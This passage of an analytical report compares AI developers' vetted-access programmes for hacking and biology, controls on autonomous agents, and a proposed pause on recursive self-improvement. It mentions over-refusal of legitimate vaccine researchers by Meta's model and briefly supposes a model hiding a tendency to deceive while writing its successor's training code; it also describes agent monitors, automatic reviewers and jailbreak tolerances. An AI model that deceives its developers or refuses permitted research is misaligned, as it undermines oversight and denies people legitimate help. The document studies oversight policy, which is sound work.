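With its safeguards off, the Opus model did better than the Mythos model that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users in September. For this kind of work, a scientist might gain more from vetted access to Opus than from switching to Mythos with its safeguards still on. The programme now offers more permissive safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

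Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the programme as "recently expanded" and invites organisations in biomedical research to apply. Approved scientists can use Mythos 5.2, but the usual 30-day data retention applies. Anthropic mentions no exemption for them like the one some cyber customers have. A drug company that wants to protect unpublished molecules may therefore have to accept the retention period or wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

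## Access to highly autonomous agents

The programmes for hacking and biology restrict the subjects a model will help with, but not how freely it can act. An *agent* is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Even an agent that only books flights can have a lot of *autonomy*, meaning freedom to work for long periods, use somebody's accounts and spend their money. OpenAI and Meta do not vet users for autonomy itself in any of the agents described below. They charge for some of these agents, release them in stages and make them ask before taking risky actions, and people can easily mistake these measures for vetting.

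### Four kinds of restriction

Consider a fraudster who wants an agent to email thousands of pensioners and ask them for money. Each kind of restriction would affect the fraudster differently:

- *Vetting the user.* The developer checks who the fraudster is and what the agent is for, and can refuse access.
- *Charging for a higher plan.* The fraudster pays and treats the fee as a business cost.
- *Releasing in stages.* The fraudster waits until the agent reaches their country or plan.
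- *Requiring permission for risky actions.* The agent asks whether it should send the emails, and the fraudster says yes.

A high price may put off some abusers, and a slow release gives the developer time to notice abuse, but neither involves checking what a customer intends. Requiring an agent to ask for permission protects users if it misunderstands them, but does little for the pensioners, because the person giving permission is the one they need protection from. They have to rely on ordinary safeguards, such as trained refusals and classifiers, which also apply to agents.

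### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working after the user closes the conversation. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a Dot that noticed its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the user approved.

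At first, individuals needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to use Dots, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). Some business plans also included Dots. On 19 November OpenAI extended Dots to another business plan and began testing them with a small number of people on the $20 Plus plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026). On 2 December it began rolling Dots out to all Plus subscribers and made them available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Users must be at least 18. In nine weeks the lowest price for an individual had fallen from $100 to $20 a month, and OpenAI had announced no new check on who the users were.

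OpenAI has given no date for free accounts, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". The September limits therefore reflected both pricing and staged release. Some of the remaining differences between plans look purely commercial. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that only Pro subscribers can text their Dot from a phone's messaging app.

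Dots originally ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity four weeks earlier. A Pro subscriber could run the model around the clock without vetting, but lighter cyber safeguards required approval through Daybreak. OpenAI thus used vetting to limit access to Astra's hacking skill and relied on other controls for its autonomy.

Most of those controls concern permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that users can write Custom Rules setting which actions a Dot may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a Dot acts.

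The strictest limit applies when a Dot looks for useful updates unprompted. Its tools then let it only read connected sources and save private notes. They can't send messages, change content in apps or control a browser, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* notes that Custom Rules can't lift the restriction. This is a firmer protection than a request for approval, which a hurried user can simply accept.

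Controls on spending are less uniform. According to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require the user's approval and a biometric check. A Dot can also make approved purchases with payment details already saved on a shop's website. The biometric check confirms that the account holder is present, but it doesn't establish that the purchase is legitimate.

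Another difficulty is how far one approval extends. Tom's Guide advises users to tell their Dot that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is a limit, not an order to buy one, and that approval of one email doesn't cover the next. This matters more since the December update. *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a Dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", though it still checks before important actions. Fewer interruptions make the agent more useful, but users then depend more on how it interprets what they agreed to.

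### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send email, book travel and pay for things, in the United States on 8 September. Anyone there could try it, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports a free allowance of up to 100 million tokens a week. Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions, so limiting Muse to people on an expensive plan would work against its business model. Of the four kinds of restriction, Meta used a staged release by country and required permission for actions, and it charged only for heavy use.

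Muse runs in a *virtual machine*, an isolated computer simulated in software. A tool called Sentinel monitors everything that leaves the virtual machine. It allows actions covered by an existing policy and prompts the user about any others. Meta designed the agent so that it can't override Sentinel or access real credentials. For each purchase, the payment company Stripe issues a card number that works only once, which limits what a thief could do with it.

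Meta could technically look inside users' virtual machines, but its policies forbid it. It plans a later version in which users hold the keys and only they can get in. That would protect private messages and bank details, but it would also leave Meta with less to review if somebody used Muse for fraud, much as zero data retention does in the cyber programmes. Losing some of that evidence matters because Meta does not vet Muse users at the start.

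### Coding agents and automatic review

Coding agents can work unattended for hours, so having them ask a person about every step would defeat their purpose. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex Cloud gives each task its own isolated environment, where it can continue while the user's computer is asleep. Isolation limits the damage from a mistake, but many tasks eventually require access to something outside that environment, such as a company server.

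In Codex's *auto-review mode*, an automatic reviewer evaluates actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them, and can block those that carry a significant risk of destructive behaviour. An organisation can adapt the review policy to its own work. A person no longer has to be present to approve each action, so the protection depends on how well the automatic reviewer judges unfamiliar commands.

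In August, OpenAI "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to switch to automatic review from *full-access mode*, which gives the agent more freedom. It changed the app's defaults and interface to steer them, but did not announce a requirement. These customers had models with reduced cyber safeguards, so an agent's mistake could do unusual harm. OpenAI did require them to be vetted, but vetting a bank's testers does not stop their agent from misreading an instruction and deleting a database.

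Other OpenAI products leave much of the control to the customer. SiliconANGLE reports that a company's administrators can authorise sensitive actions in advance and set usage limits for ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reports that the agent was available on every plan in the desktop app, so individuals could use it too. Businesses use OpenAI Presence for jobs such as billing queries and insurance claims, and they decide what the agent may do and when a person takes over.

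| Product | Vetting for autonomy | Payment | Stages | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | None; adults only | Paid plans, from $20 a month since 2 December | By plan and region | Built-in and custom rules; read-only when working unprompted |
| Muse | None | Free allowance, then subscription | United States first | Sentinel asks if no policy covers the action |
| ChatGPT Work | None | Every plan in the desktop app | Beta with companies before launch | Administrators can authorise actions in advance |
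| Codex | None; Daybreak vets for cyber work | Work counts towards the plan's limits | Cloud version announced in September | Auto-review or full-access mode |

### Why autonomy has no vetted tier

None of the products in the table requires users to pass the developer's vetting to get more autonomy. Anthropic's and Google's coding agents, and rivals to Dots such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, could have different rules for unattended work.

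Two arrangements come close to vetted access for highly autonomous agents. At launch, OpenAI switched Dots off by default for Enterprise, education and healthcare customers, so an administrator had to enable them. But that approval comes from the customer's own organisation, which mainly wants to protect itself. The other arrangement is Daybreak, but approval there gives users help with hacking rather than more autonomy, since any Plus subscriber can already leave an agent running overnight.

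Vetting is less practical for autonomous agents than for cybersecurity or biology capabilities. A penetration tester can show a certificate or a client's contract, and a virologist can point to a university post, but nobody has a comparable credential for needing an assistant that reads email at night. Almost everyone has a legitimate use for one, so developers would have to check millions of ordinary people with little to judge them by.

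The case for some vetting is that autonomy multiplies harm even when each step looks innocent. An agent could run a whole fraud by finding victims, writing to each of them and following up for weeks, which would do far more harm than a single misleading email. A developer could leave ordinary use open and ask for identity checks only above a certain volume of messages or payments, as banks do with large transfers. These checks would target fraudsters better than a $20 subscription does.

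### AI research inside the companies

AI companies also use agents to develop the next generation of models, and the agents might eventually do this work without human direction. The work happens largely inside the companies, using models that customers may not have, so there is no outside user to vet. The developer decides both what the model may do and who may use it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code does not necessarily mean better models. METR measured progress more directly, and found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

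The worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model helps build a stronger one that then does the same work faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people, but might be able to in the near future. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

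The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days between training a powerful new model and using it to develop a more advanced one. Researchers would presumably continue with the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow but not stop. People would have time to study the new model before it influenced its successor. They might, for instance, find a hidden tendency to deceive before the model wrote its successor's training code.

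Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it exempts safety work. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and delayed the full internal deployment of another.

### Objections to the wait

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses running many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

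This is a stronger objection to compulsory assessments and audits than to the wait. A small company would have to pay for an audit whether or not its model is dangerous, but a wait limited to models that advance the frontier would not apply to a model adapted to handle one firm's invoices. Much would depend on which models Congress chose to cover. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, so there could be pressure to extend the rules.

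Sacks had made a different argument in September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). In his view the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He added that product liability and customers' demand for predictable models already gave them reasons to be careful.

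Anthropic waited 14 days though no law required it to, which shows that he was partly right. The wait also shows how long the company will hold back on its own. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling even a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days is longer than six weeks and would recur with every frontier model, so a company that waited alone could lose its lead. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not remove the problem, because Google also competes at the frontier.

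Others think the proposal is too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days in total, and six of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. These totals hold only if companies would otherwise have put each model to work immediately. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

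A wait inside a company is also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. Better monitoring tools, for example, could help with both. A regulator could tell from a product's public terms whether customers need approval, but to enforce the wait it would need access to research logs and people who understand them. Embedded evaluators could provide that. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei wants the law to require them.

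## Developers without a vetted tier, and how far the field has converged

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vet customers before giving them stronger help with hacking. Of eight other large developers, only Microsoft was doing the same by late 2026. Meta and xAI have written that they may give trusted users more than they give the public. The Chinese company Moonshot weakened its model's hacking skills for everyone. Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have no publicly known programme of this kind. Vetted access for cybersecurity has become normal at the leading American developers, but most of the field has not adopted it.

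### Microsoft's restricted security model

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft launched MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) describes as the first security model the company trained in-house. The model runs only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 agents to find, confirm and repair flaws in code. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), only selected MDASH customers who have passed a review can use it.

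This is a vetted tier, but approval doesn't loosen the safeguards as it does at Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft trained the model to patch bugs and refuse offensive work, and it warns in the model card that permissive security models increase the risk of misuse and accidents. It also set the safeguards to intervene often at first, even when a user may have a legitimate defensive purpose. A penetration tester who needs a working exploit would probably get more help from OpenAI's Daybreak Red.

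The model is also much weaker at attacks than the models that rival developers restrict. It scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, where GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. Microsoft tested the released version, which includes safety training, so some of those zeros may reflect refusals rather than inability. The model did exploit some web application flaws, scoring 31.4% on the CVEBench benchmark.

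Microsoft's advertised score of about 96% on CyberGym is for MDASH as a whole, not for the small model alone. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explain in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the small model can handle up to 90% of the tasks and that MDASH sends the exceptionally hard ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft is therefore vetting customers for a cheap and thorough scanning tool that gets part of its strength from another company's general model.

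### Meta's written intentions

Meta has described vetted access on paper for both cybersecurity and biology. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta plans to make high-risk cyber capabilities available to "qualified and trusted customers where appropriate". If a model reaches Meta's threshold for dual-use hacking skill, the company will consider giving access first to defenders such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. It names its existing Llama Defender programme as one possible route.

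The biology passage is weaker. Meta lists structured access for trusted researchers among its research areas and says it sees "numerous potential benefits" in the idea, but does not commit to offering it.

Under its cyber plan, Meta first tests a model on simple hacking challenges, each against a single target with few defences. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten attempts allowed at each, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and does not deploy it until it has taken harder tests. Meta confirms the rating if the model can, for example, take over a company-sized network without setting off standard alarms.

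Meta had not reached that point in June, by its own account. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of its Muse Spark model that reasons for longer. Meta assumed that this version was about as good at hacking as Muse Spark, which reproduced 43.5% of the software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta offered the new version only as a chatbot, without the tools an agent needs to carry out an attack.

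In October Meta gave up that second protection when it began selling a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to developers through an API and a coding product. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that it made sure developers and security teams could still use the models to find flaws in their own code. Meta thus kept in its public tier defensive work that other companies put partly behind approval. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in every area with its protections in place.

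Meta has less of an excuse for lacking a vetted tier in biology. In June it couldn't rule out that its model was high risk without safeguards, and in October it reached the same conclusion about Muse Wonder. The June model scored 51.9% on a test of practical virology, slightly above GPT-5.4's 49.5%. OpenAI offers approved institutions a way around its biology safeguards, while Meta relies on refusals for everyone. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop a biological weapon, Meta's model refused 95.4% of the time and GPT-5.4 refused 74.7%. Vaccine researchers' questions can resemble those in the test, so they probably get more refusals from Meta's model than from GPT-5.4, and Meta has no programme they can apply to.

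Strict refusals also have to withstand attempts to bypass them. Meta's example of an acceptable result is at least 80% safe responses on BioTIER and at least 40% under typical adversarial attacks. A model could respond unsafely 60% of the time under such attacks and still meet that standard, although Meta may raise it for more capable models.

### xAI's exception for trusted users

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it might let its models answer otherwise restricted requests from "vetted, highly trusted users". Its examples were external safety auditors and large enterprise customers under contract. xAI kept this wording when it replaced the framework on 30 December 2025.

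No public programme seems to have followed. xAI is now SpaceX's AI division and uses the name SpaceXSI. Its nearest announcement is a partner network launched on 22 October 2026, which more than 130 companies had joined during an early-access phase. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) describes a commercial arrangement that gives partners training, tools and support for helping customers use Grok, the company's model, or for building products that work with it. None of this gives partners access to restricted capabilities.

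The exception might still be in use, since an enterprise customer could have negotiated it privately and outsiders would have no way of knowing. If only auditors use it, it is ordinary safety testing. It also has an unusual scope, covering requests that carry a foreseeable risk of mass violence, weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids acts of mass destruction even to its most trusted cyber customers.

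xAI may also have had less need of a cyber tier. In December 2025 it relied on its basic policy against hacking, which is to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent. A penetration tester's request for an exploit shows no such intent, so the model might answer it without any special approval. xAI justified this by citing outside assessments that put its models below a human professional at realistic attacks. That judgement is now a year old. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, covers a model from September that may be considerably stronger.

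xAI's biology filters block specific steps towards a weapon, such as getting round controls on restricted supplies. A biologist with a good reason to ask about one of those steps would need an exception, and xAI has announced no way to apply for one.

### Why open weights can't be gated

A vetted tier works because every request passes through the developer's servers. The developer can look up the account, apply the safeguards that go with it, record the request, and close the account if something goes wrong. Someone who downloads a model's weights runs the model on their own computers, where the developer can do none of this. That person can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

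Vetting people before they download the weights would not help for long, because one approved user could pass on a copy. Forkast, a trade publication, puts the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 1.4 terabytes and points out that anyone can run them on machines with no internet connection. A licence can't replace vetting either. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, certain businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but internal use is exempt, so a criminal group that keeps the model to itself would not need approval.

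A developer can switch off a dangerous ability it later discovers in a hosted model, but not in a model whose weights it has published. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It could not control what people did with the model after release, so it tried to limit what the model could do. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot had found hacking material and vulnerability-research tasks in two stages of training. These were the text the model learned from midway through training and reinforcement learning, in which a model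 practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general programming.

Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by comparing the model with a similar version trained without it. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The Next Web gives the predecessor's score as 33%. If all three scores come from the same test, the unfiltered version gained 57.5 points over the predecessor, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

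The unfiltered version scored close to the maximum, so filtering might make a bigger difference on harder attacks than on this test. Even so, the result suggests that removing hacking lessons leaves most of the skill in place, since understanding memory errors well enough to fix them provides much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

Filtering holds up better against jailbreaks than trained refusals do, because a jailbreak can bypass a refusal but can't supply a skill the model never learned. Anyone who wants the skill has to collect suitable data and train the model further, which takes money and expertise. Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders as much as from attackers. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but those organisations get the weakened model too.

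Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so if rivals keep releasing models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can publish increasingly dangerous models and still comply, as long as they stay slightly behind. OpenAI and Google define their capability thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of what other companies have released.

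Moonshot could also have combined filtering with vetting by publishing the filtered weights for everyone and keeping an unfiltered version on its own servers for approved defenders. It had trained at least a test model of that kind, but did not announce such an offer.

### Amazon, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Amazon takes part in vetted access mainly as Anthropic's customer and distributor. Its cloud division was a launch partner of Project Glasswing and sells Claude through Bedrock. Amazon has no publicly known vetted tier for the models it trains itself.

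Mistral, a French company, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published open-weight models, which they can't restrict after release. But all three also sell access to models on their own servers, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private. They could vet accounts on those services, as OpenAI does, so open weights only partly explain why they have no vetted tier. Their models' weaker hacking ability or a lack of demand might explain the rest.

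### Launches from February to October 2026

The table lists the main launches and expansions of vetted access.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Launch | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber, with identity checks for individuals | Cyber |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Project Glasswing | Cyber |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Cyber |
| 16 April | OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | Biology |
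| 9 June | Anthropic | Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, alongside the public Fable 5 | Cyber |
| 21 July | Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Cyber |
| 27 July | Microsoft | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Cyber |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | Cyber |
| By late August | Anthropic | Life Sciences Verification Program | Biology |
| 2 September | Google | Fairwind Program | Cyber |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three tiers in the Cyber Verification Program | Cyber |
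| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, for some defenders first | Cyber |

Four developers opened cyber programmes in less than six months. Microsoft was the last, in July, and none of the other seven developers followed. Later launches extended existing programmes or, in Anthropic's case, added biology. In October, the two newest entrants to the debate chose approaches other than vetting. Meta put defensive security work in its public tier, and Moonshot filtered its training data.

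### Where the developers agree

| Developer | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working tier | Working tier | No tier known |
| OpenAI | Working tier | Working tier | No vetting for autonomy in Dots or Codex |
| Google | Working tier | No tier known | No tier known |
| Microsoft | Working tier, for one small model | No tier known | No tier known |
| Meta | Written intention | Idea under research | No vetting; the Muse agent asks permission |
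| xAI | Written exception, no public programme | Written exception, no public programme | No tier known |
| Moonshot | Hacking data removed from training | No tier known | No tier known |
| Amazon | No tier known for its own models | No tier known | No tier known |
| Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | No tier known | No tier known | No tier known |

The table supports a claim of convergence only in cybersecurity, and only among some developers. Four of the eleven run a working vetted tier for cybersecurity, including the three that make the strongest closed models. Only two run one for biology, and none is known to vet users before giving an agent more freedom to act.

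Even the four cyber programmes have little in common beyond approving customers. Anthropic and OpenAI accept individuals for defensive work, whereas Google's terms are written for organisations. Approved Microsoft customers get a cautious model, while approved OpenAI customers can get one that rarely refuses to build an exploit. The statement that "frontier developers vet users for cyber capabilities" is true of the leading companies, but it doesn't mean that approval unlocks similar capabilities at each.

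Some entries are also more certain than others. A working tier leaves public evidence, such as an application form or a list of partners. But some developers without a known tier could be making exceptions for individual customers through private contracts, which leave no public evidence.

### Similar capabilities

The field may have converged because several developers built dangerous models at about the same time and faced the same problem. If so, a company would introduce a vetted tier when its models became good at hacking, and companies with weaker models would not have one.

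The early launches fit this well. OpenAI started its pilot alongside its most capable security model at the time, and Anthropic built Glasswing around a model that Epoch AI later placed well ahead of the trend. xAI said it relied on basic refusals because of weaker hacking ability, and Meta reported similarly modest results. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside test, reports that Meta's model has solid foundational knowledge, which is well short of the abilities that alarmed Anthropic.

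The danger of the models launched in July can't by itself explain why they were restricted. Google's first restricted model found only slightly more flaws in V8 than the ordinary model it was based on, and Microsoft's scored zero on ExploitGym. Neither company was holding back anything like Mythos. They may have been preparing for stronger models, and Google did have one by September.

The evidence from biology doesn't fit this explanation either. Meta and OpenAI both concluded that their models could be dangerous without safeguards, and the models scored similarly in virology, but only OpenAI opened a vetted-access programme. Capability seems to make a company act against misuse but still leave it free to choose between vetting some users and refusing everyone.

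### Imitation and shared customers

OpenAI's programme began two months before Glasswing, so not every developer was copying Anthropic, but Glasswing seems to have quickened the pace. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Glasswing, and ITPro's *It delivers world-class performance at 50 percent of the cost* describes a rush by AI companies into the security market, "sparked by Anthropic's Claude Mythos". OpenAI must have started work on the model earlier, because a week is too short to plan and train a new variant, but it could have brought the announcement forward.

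The same reasoning applies to July, when Microsoft launched MAI-Cyber-1-Flash days after Google rolled out CodeMender, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception*. Microsoft can't have built its model in response to Google within a week, but both companies had had more than three months to respond to Mythos. Google had at first ruled out a separate frontier model for security, then released a small specialised one. Microsoft was watching its rivals, since Suleyman and Gallot measured their system directly against Mythos, Gemini and GPT.

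The programmes also grew more alike after they opened. OpenAI and Anthropic started with opposite approaches, but both ended up with a defensive level that is easier to access and an offensive level that is harder to access. The companies seem to have learned from each other, though they could also have reached the design separately, since *Asymmetry by Design* described similar tiers in June 2025.

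The influence of shared customers is harder to separate from imitation, because some of the customers were also rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division were launch partners of Glasswing, so they could see what Anthropic required of them and what they got in return. Google and Microsoft had their own programmes within four months. Amazon is not known to have started one, which suggests that being a customer was not enough to make a company do so.

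Ordinary customers may have mattered too. A bank that buys models from several developers would benefit if they all accepted the same evidence and security controls. But if demand from large companies were enough to create a tier, xAI should probably have one, since its partners serve customers up to the size of the 20 largest American companies. The launch dates aren't enough to establish whether customer demand mattered. That would take evidence from inside the companies, such as customer requests made before a launch.

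### Government pressure

The US government was working with some developers before they opened vetted tiers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and do joint research with the companies on evaluating and reducing risks. The agreements did not cover which customers a company should accept. They also came 17 months before the first cyber programme, so they are at most a distant cause of the vetted tiers. Regular testing may still have made both companies more alert to what their models could do.

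Executive Order 14409, on AI security, dates from June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already opened their programmes by then, so the order can't have caused them. Forkast gives 1 August as the deadline for the White House framework that the order established. Google and Microsoft launched their restricted models 11 and 5 days before that deadline, respectively. They may have wanted to show that they were acting responsibly before the framework arrived, but the dates fit a response to Mythos equally well.

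The government's direct interventions had clearer effects. In June it restricted who could use Mythos 5. It now reviews applicants for Anthropic's highest cyber tier, and it helped develop the company's biology programme. Government pressure has therefore influenced who gets into existing programmes more than whether developers create them.

Developers without a tier were under pressure too. In late June, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) linked a wave of investment in agent security to growing scrutiny of which models the White House might pull. Meta responded, at least in part, by hiring specialists in testing and protecting AI systems, which made its public products safer without sorting customers into tiers.

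All four developers with a working cyber tier are American, and none of the four non-American developers has one. US government influence may not explain this, since Meta, xAI and Amazon are also American and lack such a tier. The non-American companies are also the ones that most often publish their weights, so nationality may only be a proxy for other differences.

The Indian Express reports that, in the week before Moonshot's announcement, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have filtered its training data well before then, so the proposal did not cause the filtering, although the company may have expected such rules. If the final rules treat published weights as an export, Chinese developers could have to weaken their open models or stop publishing them.

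The dates favour a mixed explanation. Dangerous capabilities gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to start, competition after Mythos probably drew in Google and Microsoft, and the US government then shaped the strictest levels. How much customers contributed is unknown.

### Evidence that would change the finding

The clearest counterexample to the claim that vetting is shared practice would be a leading developer that gave every customer the capabilities its rivals restrict. Google, for example, could sell the version of Gemini 4 Carbon without cyber safeguards to anyone with a paid account. That version outscored OpenAI's most restricted model on ExploitGym. Such a release would show that vetting is a choice some companies make, and would put commercial pressure on the others to drop their requirements.

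In September, Anthropic began allowing the public to use its models to search source code for flaws. If developers keep moving abilities into the public tier without adding new ones to the vetted tier, the vetted programmes could continue to exist but matter less each year.

Meta promised a full safety report on Muse Wonder in October. If the report shows that the model without safeguards exceeded Meta's cyber threshold, Meta released a model with dangerous hacking capabilities to the public, protected only by refusals and monitoring, even though it had written that it would consider giving defenders access first. If the model stayed below the threshold, Meta's lack of a vetted tier remains consistent with its plan.

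An outside comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with the restricted American models would be the important evidence on open weights. K3.1 Pro's 81% score comes from Moonshot's own test and can't be compared with scores on ExploitGym. The Decoder reports that the earlier Kimi K3 was far behind leading US models at building exploits. If K3.1 Pro had caught up, anyone could download capabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for approved customers, and the four tiers would restrict only the most convenient way to get them.

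Other evidence would show wider convergence. A contract showing that xAI unlocks restricted answers for an enterprise customer would add a fifth developer to those offering vetted access, and a public biology programme at Google or Meta would make biology look much more like cybersecurity.

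## Who pays, who profits and who is left out

Developers earn most of their money from the public tier, and the vetted tier helps them sell more to customers who do security or biology work. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, mainly from Claude models and applications such as Claude Code. Anthropic's vetted program, Project Glasswing, had about 200 members in June. To supply a tenth of that revenue, they would have had to spend about $8.5 million each in three months. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that only about 1,900 of Anthropic's customers brought in $1 million or more in a year.

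Anthropic was also growing fast before it had much restricted access to sell. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, reports annualised revenue of $47 billion in late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to business customers and Claude Code. At that point about 50 partners had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was covering much of their use with free credits. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes the growth partly to Mythos. Both accounts could be right if the model's reputation brought in customers who then bought something else, but the reported figures don't separate revenue by access tier.

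The vetted tier also leads customers towards larger contracts. Anthropic runs Mythos in its code scanner, Claude Security, only for customers on Enterprise plans, and bills the scans as ordinary token use with no extra fee. A bank that wants to scan its code this way therefore has to buy an Enterprise plan, which its lawyers and programmers will probably use too.

### Prices and the cost of one scan

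Developers charge by the token, and they charge less for what a model reads (input) than for what it writes (output). In April Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, to apply after the free research preview. That was five times the price of the public Claude Opus 4.8, which Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* gives as $5 and $25. The premium ended on 9 June, when Anthropic began charging $10 and $50 for both Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November price as $8 and $40, and CloudZero reports that Mythos 5.2 costs the same.

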